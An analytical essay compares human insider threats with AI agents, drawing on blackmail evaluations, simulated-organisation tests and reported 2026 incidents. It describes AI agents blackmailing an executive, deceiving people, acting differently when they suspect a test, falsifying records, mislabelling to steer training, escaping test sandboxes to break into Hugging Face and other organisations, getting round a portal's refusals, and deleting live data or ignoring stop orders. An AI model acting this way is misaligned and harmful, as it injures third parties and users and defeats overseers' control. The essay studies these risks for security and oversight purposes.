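Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the best-known test of an AI agent as a malicious insider, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an email agent at a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's mail and send messages without approval.

In the main version, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. Emails showed that the company was taking a more global direction, and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace Alex later that day with a model whose goals matched the new direction. Other emails showed that Johnson was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often the model tried to blackmail Johnson.

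They also tested the replacement threat and the goal conflict separately. In one version, Alex had no set goal and the new model would have the same priorities. In another, Alex faced no threat, but a supposed competitor that shared its goal asked for secret defense blueprints. The table gives the rates for six of the 16 models.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaked blueprints: goal conflict only |
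|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |

The blackmail took no hacking or programming. A model had to connect two facts about Johnson, both in the mailbox, and email him. Some models also used their knowledge of who mattered to him to decide whom else to tell. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to his wife, posing as an automated security alert, and invented a company policy that required it to inform her. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed the affair to the whole staff, reasoning that this could cost Johnson his credibility and perhaps his job.

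Anthropic's researchers varied the threat, the goal, the instructions and whether the model considered if the situation was real, but not how much the model knew about the company. Their main scenarios always included the affair, along with emails suggesting that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. These details made blackmail look like the only option. An agent that didn't know the board was unreachable might have written to it.

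In the control version, the mailbox still revealed the affair, but the researchers removed the threat and the conflict over goals, and no model blackmailed anyone. In the matching control for the blueprints, one model leaked them once in 100 runs. These controls show only that an agent needed a motive as well as the information. The experiment measured how often models chose to do harm, not how much damage they did, so it can't show whether a better-informed agent would have done more.

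Instructions helped only partly. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 three prohibitions, including not to use people's private affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information to outsiders. Its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its leak rate fell from 96% to 75%.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when the researchers asked it to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 further runs with this question, it stated that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and blackmailed in 6.5% of those runs. It stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It gave no verdict in the other 13.8%. Even if it blackmailed in all the runs without a verdict, the overall rate would be about 30%, compared with 86% or more in the runs without the question. The mailbox was the same in every run, so the question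 changed the model's behavior without adding to its knowledge of the company. Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

### Objections to the setting

Anthropic acknowledged two weaknesses in the design. The scenarios forced the models to choose between failure and harm, when a real agent would usually have other options. They also put the important facts close together, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because a story would not otherwise mention it. The second weakness matters more for contextual knowledge, because the main experiments removed most of the work an agent would have to do in a real archive: finding the email about the affair among thousands of others, realizing what it meant and connecting it with the plan to replace the model.

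Later Anthropic research supports the suspicion that the models were partly acting out a plot. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that Claude Opus 4 and its sibling models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems often do in fiction. Their safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included little about acting on their own with tools. In a related test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut one blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The high rates in 2025 may therefore be due more to gaps in training than to how readily an agent exploits a company's secrets.

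Newer models differ greatly on the same test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, another account of the same research, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. For *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, independent researchers ran Anthropic's scenarios on 22 models from nine developers. In some added conditions, they told the model that a compliance team would review its actions, or that no human would.

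GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models blackmailed in at most 1% of runs under every condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 94%. A few models behaved differently depending on supervision. GPT-4.1 blackmailed 24 percentage points more often when it appeared to be unwatched than when it was given notice of a review, although the researchers note that the notice may have served as a hint to behave.

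Low scores may not reflect how a model would behave at a real company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test, and one reader of the post suggested that the recent GPT and Claude models scored so well because they recognized the test. Models trained after June 2025 may also have seen the scenario in their training data, because Anthropic published it. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the publication.

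Direct training can produce a misleading score too. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, which reduced blackmail but did not improve behavior on other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, scored close to zero for blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

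The LessWrong results also suggest that this kind of harm requires little raw capability. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, impersonated another employee and hinted at the affair without making an open threat, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B threatened Johnson outright. Two of the smallest models could not carry out a coherent blackmail plan, but one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs, which took little more than complying with a request.

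Some of the most capable models in the comparison did the least harm, probably because their developers trained them to avoid it. The prompt gave every model the relevant facts, so the results don't show whether less capable models could have found those facts on their own.

### How missing context limits capable models

Research on ordinary work gives a better idea of how much an agent loses when it doesn't know an organization well. The strongest early evidence comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. The trial included 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

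The developers listed 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most of those who used AI worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that could search and change the project's files. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

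Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, two of which concern knowledge of the project. The developers knew their own code so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. The developers also reported that the AI did not use important unwritten knowledge about the project. It could search the same files, but it lacked what they had learned from years of working on the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

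The researchers also had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation, tests or the required formatting. These requirements depend largely on each project's own standards, which a model with strong general coding ability may not know or follow.

This part of the evidence is much weaker than the 19% figure. The researchers randomized the use of AI but not the amount of context, and they describe their analysis of causes as speculative. The other three causes they identified were developers' excessive optimism about AI, its unreliability, and the projects' size and complexity. An open-source project also has no payroll, approval limits or managers on leave, so it only partly resembles a company.

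METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, including 10 from the first. The original developers took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, as METR (2026) reported in February. Both ranges of uncertainty include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the missing tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most.

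The second trial is a weak test of the idea that missing context was holding the models back. After the first trial, Becker and colleagues suggested that AI might help much more on small, new projects, where there is less history to know. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and newer, but these developers had a smaller measured gain than those working on the old, familiar projects. The selection problems could explain this. Newer agents may also have become better at learning a project from its files, though the trial did not measure this.

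METR has also used less demanding measures. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 sessions by seven of METR's technical staff. A model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, which gave time savings of between 1.5 and 13 times. The researcher who did the analysis believes the real gain is substantially lower. METR has also surveyed 349 technical workers on how much value AI adds to their work, but such impressions can be very inaccurate, as developers' estimates in the first trial were off by 39 percentage points.

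The trials suggest that lack of context limited capable models in early 2025 and that newer models probably overcome more of the problem. But lack of context may limit harm less than it limits useful work. To contribute good code, an agent has to meet all of the project's standards, while it needs only one secret to blackmail an executive. Gemini needed only one missing check in the code to hide a change.

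### Agents in simulated organizations

Lynch and colleagues ran their research-project scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, by making an unauthorized backup. The other ten models never acted covertly in their 200 runs, although many openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission. Every model had access to the same information about the team and its code, so the differences come from the models themselves. Gemini suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model, but it was only slightly more likely to hide its actions in those runs than in the rest.

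Another simulation shows that contextual knowledge can help an agent prevent harm. A founder who was closing his startup asked an agent on his laptop to tell investors they would share $180,000. The company's files showed a $35,000 personal transfer to the founder and a note in which the lawyer told him not to send any figure until she had approved it. In the main example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the notices. After reading about the transfer and seeing the lawyer's note, it wrote a misleading reply to a suspicious investor and replaced the record of the transfer with a general reserve. In a similar run, the model recognized that the figure understated the money available and refused to send the notice.

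In a third run, GPT-5.5 found stronger evidence of the fraud, passed it to the lawyer and later warned the investors, though the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the agent acted on private information and could have been mistaken. Without seeing the files, it could not have known anything was wrong.

DeepSeek V4 falsified the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

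Each of these counts comes from a fixed scenario, so they can't show how the rates would change if the agent knew less. Researchers could test this by adapting the MITRE experiment to a strong and a weak model, varying the company records each one receives instead of its intent. They would also have to check that neither model recognized the version with fewer records as a test.

One experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes closer, because it changed a single fact about how a company used an agent's work. The researchers told each model that it was a classifier in its developer's training process. The model read transcripts in which a Claude model refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help maintain a system for surveilling citizens, and had to label whether the Claude model had followed its instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

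In the standard version, the prompt stated that the company would use transcripts with that label to discourage such behavior in future models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. The rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt stated that the company would discourage the behavior labeled "compliant" instead, and to 27.8% when the researchers removed the sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls in the standard version and 3.3% in the reversed one. The transcripts, task and permissions stayed the same, so the models were responding to what they had learned about the company's procedure.

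Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels, between 1.1% and 14.4% in the standard version. But the researchers had chosen refusals over issues that Claude models tend to care about, so the comparison may be unfair to Claude. The fact the researchers varied was also not purely about the organization. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning treated the labels as training for future versions of itself, which is closer to situational awareness than to knowledge of the organization.

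The researchers then kept the standard warning but defined "non-compliant" more strictly, so that it clearly covered ethical refusals. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels dropped to 6.7%. In about three-quarters of calls it returned no valid label, mostly because it declined to give one, which a company would notice much more easily than a false label.

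## Agents that entered other organizations' systems in 2026

In the simulations, researchers gave the agent facts about a fictional employer. In the best-documented real incidents of 2026, AI agents broke into organizations they had no connection with and knew almost nothing about. Most of these break-ins happened while AI companies were testing or training models with some safeguards switched off, and much of the public evidence comes from those companies. As with the human cases, the questions are what the agent knew about the victim, how technically capable it was, what access it started with and how much damage it did.

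### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents left one another messages on a server that supplied software packages and used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the activity, and some Sol agents also took part.

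Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were highly capable and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Hugging Face had given them no access, but they found login credentials that some of its users had exposed on the public internet.

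The agents knew very little about Hugging Face itself. Many guessed that it might store solutions to their tasks or records of earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the program that would score their work, though the researchers did not check the labels in detail. One agent that directed many of the others hoped that Hugging Face's computers also ran the programs the agents had to attack, so that the agents could swap in easier ones. It called this unlikely in its message, and the agents it sent to look found no connection.

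The agents also misunderstood OpenAI's procedures. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags for their tasks. But the published paper on ExploitGym led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

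The agents knew in general how the test works but lacked one fact about how OpenAI ran it. With that fact, they might have cheated on the test without entering Hugging Face's systems, so a lack of contextual knowledge probably made this incident worse. That lack was not the only cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

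### What the agents learned on the way

An agent posted the first working Hugging Face credentials on the message board on July 10. By early on July 12, agents had reached several of the company's internal systems and were sharing private files and further credentials, so newcomers did not have to discover any of this themselves. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined the attack, most of them quickly. One agent that was running out of time sent its notes to another with the same task and more time left, a much more complete handover than a new employee usually gets.

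The agents learned mostly technical information, such as which machines they could reach and what data these held. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe agents learning how Hugging Face's staff worked or what they checked. Some agents did request access to private datasets through the ordinary procedure, and a few requests succeeded. Another agent considered emailing a dataset's owner from somebody else's account. It asked the other agents first, and one vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access.

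OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of the damage. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. Neither company has given a dollar figure for the damage and response costs, which prevents a direct comparison with the human cases.

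The damage to Hugging Face might have been much greater if the agents had meant to cause harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical postmortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent chose not to delete or restart the company's machines because of the ethical risk, although it continued to use stolen credentials. The agents were trying to get information about a test, so the incident does not show how much more damage they could have done if they had known the company better.

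OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents or exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

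### OpenAI's own research systems

OpenAI was also a victim, and in its case the agents were closer to insiders because it had given them a shared login to the package server so that they could install software. In late June, agents used that login to gain administrator control of the server. On July 4 they used the server so heavily that it became unavailable, and OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it. Between July 13 and July 19, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers.

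The agents had some knowledge of these systems. Since May they had been posting notes on the server about how to get around its restrictions. Rebuilding the server erased the notes, but agents had a new message board running within about a day after the tests restarted. The research model behind most of the activity was trained during the weeks when agents were using the first board, so it may have learned to look for one. OpenAI found that this training rewarded agents for probing the limits of their environment, and thinks this may have contributed. A capable model might also have come up with the idea from scratch, and it is unclear from the published accounts which happened.

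OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. But it quarantined the research model and delayed training runs for its most advanced models, which was probably expensive, though it gives no figure. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the break-in to the research cluster, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened there.

### Three organizations in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organizations, three in total. In each test, the model had to find a hidden flag by breaking into a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding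 between Anthropic and Irregular, the company providing the test environment, had left internet access available.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It had no information about this company beyond the name, but it took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that it expected a made-up company to install. The package was publicly available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans software packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to enter more of its systems, although it had not known the company existed when it published the package.

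In the last case, an unreleased Claude model failed to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. A dishonest employee can usually steal only from his employer, so he gains by learning its weak points. The model had thousands of possible victims and could break into one with poor security without knowing anything else about it.

None of these break-ins took advanced technical ability either. Anthropic describes the methods as basic and says that Claude did not find or exploit any complex weaknesses. They did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but they involved six runs instead of some 700 agents working together, so the difference may have little to do with the models' capability.

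### Mistaking real systems for test ones

Anthropic attributes these incidents mainly to the model's false belief that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026. The model that had scanned 9,000 targets, however, stopped after working out that the machine it had entered had no connection with the exercise.

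Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the company's systems were real but continued. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Many of OpenAI's agents also recognized that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One refused to take part for that reason, but most continued. Mistaken beliefs therefore explain some of the harm, but in other cases the agent knew the relevant fact and went ahead anyway.

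Recognizing whether a system is real or simulated requires situational awareness more than knowledge of an organization. Anthropic suggests that its newer models may respond better when they discover that a target is real, but cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison and that each model faced a different test.

According to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The report gives no details of what the model knew or what damage it did.

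### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent assigned to find information on public medical spending broke into an Australian government website in June. It was running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament in November, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusals.

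The agent probably needed to know only that Medicare published such statistics. It had no account on the portal and entered through a page open to the public. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". The portal was also old, and the government has since decided to replace it.

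The damage seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had also read parts of the portal's program files and left a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The agency rated the impact as low but took the portal offline, and the government set up a task force.

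Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach for almost 12 weeks. OpenAI had recorded it internally by August 12 and reported it on September 10, in an email that Services Australia saw the next day. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without that report. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Unlike some human fraudsters, these agents went undetected without knowing when or how their victims checked, apparently because nobody was watching closely. Hugging Face had better monitoring and detected the attack on its own within days.

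OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, including the operators of at least five Australian government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing tests going back to November 2025. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and Kwon said this allowed it to report another incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The number of known cases therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly AI companies look for them.

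### Agents that damaged the organizations using them

Agents have also harmed the organizations and people they worked for. These cases are more like insider harm, because the agent had permission to work on the systems it damaged. The evidence for them is much weaker, since it consists mainly of brief news reports and posts by developers.

In April 2026 a coding agent in Cursor, running a Claude Opus model, was doing a routine task at a startup called PocketOS. In a developer forum post, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) says that the agent found a key to the company's cloud systems in the company's code. The agent used the key to delete the live database, and the backups were lost as well. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, also reports that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent did not need to hack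 anything because the company had left the key where it could read it.

Another agent, Claude Opus 5, destroyed a database in July after confusing the live environment with the test one, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The developer could recover only part of the data from backups. Mythos 5 had similarly mistaken the real internet for a simulation, but in this case the agent harmed its own user.

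The most detailed account concerns a developer who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to repair software for analyzing stock options. He told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, 10 of the 11 jobs went well. In the last one, the agent had to clear out an old test folder and did not detect that 614 of the folders inside were links to the developer's live files. It deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, including 48,218 live ones. It also destroyed the stored history he needed to restore them, and he had no copy elsewhere. The only source for the story is a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

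In October, the Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season of a television show, destroying months of work.

Instructions did not always prevent the damage. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* describes a February case in which Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave the assistant OpenClaw access to her email. It had worked correctly on a test account, but in her main mailbox it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and did not stop when she ordered it to.

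### Comparing the incidents

The table covers the cases described in enough detail to compare. The entries on knowledge are inferences from what each agent did, as they were for most of the human insiders.

| Victim | Knowledge of the victim | Technical methods | Access at the start | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Very little, then its technical layout | Advanced | None | Internal data, credentials and private code taken |
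| OpenAI | Some, about a shared server | Advanced | Shared login to that server | Server outage, delayed training runs |
| Three organizations in Anthropic's tests | At most a name | Basic | None | Credentials taken, live data exposed, malware run on 15 systems |
| Medicare portal | Public information | Fairly simple | Public web page | Non-public statistics and file names read |
| PocketOS | The company's code | Ordinary commands | Code that contained a key | Live database and backups deleted |
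| Claude Code user | His files, but not how folders were linked | Ordinary commands | His working files | 48,218 live files deleted |

To break into other organizations' systems, the agents needed a way onto the internet and enough skill to get past the victim's defenses, but they do not seem to have needed knowledge of the victim. The skill required varied widely. The agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses at Hugging Face and weak passwords in Anthropic's cases. These agents mostly took or exposed information. The known losses from deleted data came from agents that already had access to the systems they damaged and needed only ordinary commands. As in the human sabotage cases, the damage then depended largely on whether the victim had good backups.

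Knowledge could help a human insider choose a target, but more knowledge would have reduced the damage in two of these accidents. The agent that deleted the 48,218 files was trying to protect the originals and didn't realize that the folders led to them. Another agent confused the live database with the test one. No agent in the table's accidents used its knowledge of a company's people or procedures to harm it, as Gemini did in the simulated research project.

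The two groups of incidents also became known in different ways. AI companies found most of the break-ins, including ones that did little harm, by searching their own test records. The accidents inside companies became public because the owners complained or because reporters found the losses striking, so a case where an agent deletes a file and restores it an hour later will rarely be reported. This makes the agents inside companies look more destructive by comparison.

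Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has an interest in a high count. Even an accurate count would lack a comparison group, just as the files on human insiders do.

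## The argument from human insiders to AI agents

Someone who thinks an AI agent's knowledge of an organization matters more than its general capability could argue from the human cases in three steps:

1. Among human insiders, knowledge of the organization goes with greater damage more than technical skill does.
2. An AI agent at work stands in the same relation to the organization as an employee.
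3. So contextual knowledge should count for more than raw capability when a company judges how much harm an agent could do.

The conclusion assumes that whatever predicts greater damage among people also predicts it among agents. The first two steps don't establish this. The assumption would be reasonable if agents differed from one another in the same ways as employees do, and by similar amounts.

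### Knowledge and skill among people

The first step relies mainly on evidence about fraud. Long-serving employees caused larger losses than newer colleagues of the same rank, and in the 2008 study of IT and telecommunications companies, non-technical staff caused most of the largest losses. These findings fit an explanation from Martin and Mercer (2025) in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach people who manage AI. They write that insiders are better placed than outsiders to do harm because they have the organization's trust and legitimate access, understand the organization and its security, and may have authority over other people.

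Martin and Mercer do not rank these advantages, and the loss figures can't be used to rank them either, because long service usually brings access and authority as well as knowledge. There is much better support for the narrower claim that most insiders in the case files needed little technical skill. But access could be why they needed so little, and if so, the same argument would lead a company to judge an agent first by its permissions.

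Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises employers on insiders and other threats, takes this approach with people. Under its *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance*, employers look for risk according to each role's access to the organization's assets.

An insider's own skill also matters less when someone else supplies it. Martin and Mercer think the insiders who could do the most harm are those whom a capable outside group recruits and directs, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. At Coinbase, for example, outsiders who knew how to exploit customer data bribed support staff who could access it. The case files may therefore understate the value of skill, because they describe the employee and often contain less about the people directing him. An AI agent can have both the skill and the access, so nobody needs to recruit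 an insider to combine them.

### Whether an agent is like an employee

In June 2026 Apollo Research defended the second step of the argument in a policy memo written with the AI Policy Network. The memo calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. It starts by reducing US government definitions to two elements: an insider has authorized access and does something that damages national security, intentionally or not.

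The authors argue that AI models now meet the first condition because the US military runs them on classified networks. As evidence for the second, they cite tests in which models leaked information, sabotaged work or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. They also count ordinary mistakes, since the definitions cover careless employees as well as malicious ones.

The memo supports extending insider programs to AI better than it supports weighing context above capability. Following a US government guide, it counts "special understanding" of an organization as part of authorized access. This definition is convenient for policy because a program that covers access then also covers knowledge. But treating knowledge as a kind of access makes it impossible to tell whether an agent's knowledge or its permissions pose the greater danger.

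The claim that the risks are indistinguishable is also about kinds of harm. A model that leaks a classified report does the same damage as an analyst who leaks it, but the factors that make some analysts' leaks worse than others may not do the same for models' leaks. The authors describe six human insiders, including a network engineer and an IT specialist as well as an Army intelligence analyst and a senior analyst of Cuba. They don't compare how much damage each one did, so these cases don't help show whether the same factors apply to models.

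Martin and Mercer are more cautious about the comparison. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They then propose six variables for describing both kinds of insider:

- whether the insider acts deliberately
- whether an outsider directs the insider
- how well the insider hides
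- when the insider turns harmful
- what access the insider has
- how competent the insider is

This list omits understanding of the organization, which Martin and Mercer named among an insider's advantages. A company that described an agent by these six variables would record the agent's skill and access, but not what it knew about the company.

They also thought an AI was unlikely to turn hostile merely because its owner was about to retire it, since current models are not self-aware. Two months later, Anthropic published its blackmail simulation, in which Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed the executive even when it faced replacement without any conflict of goals. Comparing the AI to resentful departing employees would have predicted this result better than the reasons they gave for rejecting that comparison. But Anthropic's later research suggested that the model was partly acting out a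 story, so the similar behavior does not show a similar cause.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field based on interviews and a workshop with experts, argues that agents combine an insider's broad access to a company's systems with outside hackers' ability to act in large numbers. Security methods for insiders rely on people watching other people, which works because an organization has few privileged employees. Agents can work at machine speed, coordinate with copies of themselves and run thousands of probes at once, which could overwhelm the people watching them.

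Agents also lack an employee's physical access. Gekker and colleagues note that an agent cannot plug in a USB device, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook unless a person helps. Several human saboteurs relied on physical access, such as the man who returned to his cancer research project after hours and the telecommunications employee who used a contractor's badge to enter a control room.

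Another difference is that knowing an organization may matter less for an AI agent than for a human insider. Many companies require a second person to approve a sensitive action, which works because the two people know different things and make different mistakes. Gekker and colleagues warn that two agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. A dishonest clerk may need years to learn what her reviewer tends to miss, but an agent might be able to guess, without learning anything about the company, what a reviewer built on the same model would miss.

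Gekker and two of his co-authors work for Irregular, a security company that could gain business from their recommendations. They disclosed this, and RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers check the paper. Gekker and his co-authors argue that agents are part insider and part outsider. They did not measure this, but the attack on Hugging Face fits their description well, because it involved about 700 agents and human employees cannot be copied.

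### Capability, opportunity and motivation

NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* lists three things a person needs to cause a deliberate insider incident. They are capability (the ability to carry out the act), opportunity (access and a reasonable expectation of success), and motivation (a reason to act). According to NPSA, each affects the others, since a strongly motivated person may try to gain skills or create opportunities.

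Organizational knowledge can count as capability or opportunity. The motor vehicle employee who got false paperwork approved in advance could not have carried out her fraud without knowing the procedure. The bank insider who avoided the audits already had the access he needed, and his knowledge made him more likely to succeed. NPSA's framework therefore includes knowledge in what an insider needs, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give knowledge relative to skill.

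In AI agents, one factor in the framework can produce another. A capable agent can create its own opportunity by finding credentials that its owner never meant it to have. An agent's expectation of success can also be wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so largely because they expected a check that OpenAI had not included in its test.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, compared NPSA's advice with a safety case they had drafted. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs was for RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker that wants to use a coding agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products. They found that their safety case covered capability and opportunity but included little about motivation.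 They had assumed that the agent was misaligned and asked whether the company would catch what it did.

That assumption is sensible for designing checks, because a company can't be sure what an agent will try to do. It is less useful for choosing between agents. In Anthropic's blackmail test, models with the same mailbox and permissions differed greatly in how often they turned to blackmail. A company that scored agents only on capability and context would miss the largest difference between those models.

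An agent's motive may also depend on its capability and context. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes a METR report on the risk that AI models inside an AI company could start running without the company's permission. He attributes the motive to developers training models to be very aggressive about solving problems, or at least about convincing people that they have solved them. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

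An agent can find a task hard because it lacks skill or doesn't know how the organization works. If difficulty leads agents to cheat, either gap could make harm more likely, even though it would leave the agent less able to do harm. The Hugging Face attack is consistent with this, since the agents mostly discussed tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved.

### Few highly skilled people in the records

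Few of the fraudsters in the human records held technical jobs or used technical methods. If the records include hardly any highly skilled insiders, they can't show how much damage such insiders do.

Suppose that insiders are scored for skill from 1 to 10, and that everyone scoring 8 or below causes a $100,000 loss while everyone scoring above 8 causes a $10 million loss. A researcher who sampled only people scoring 1 to 6 would find no link between skill and damage, and might conclude that skill is unimportant. Statisticians call this problem range restriction.

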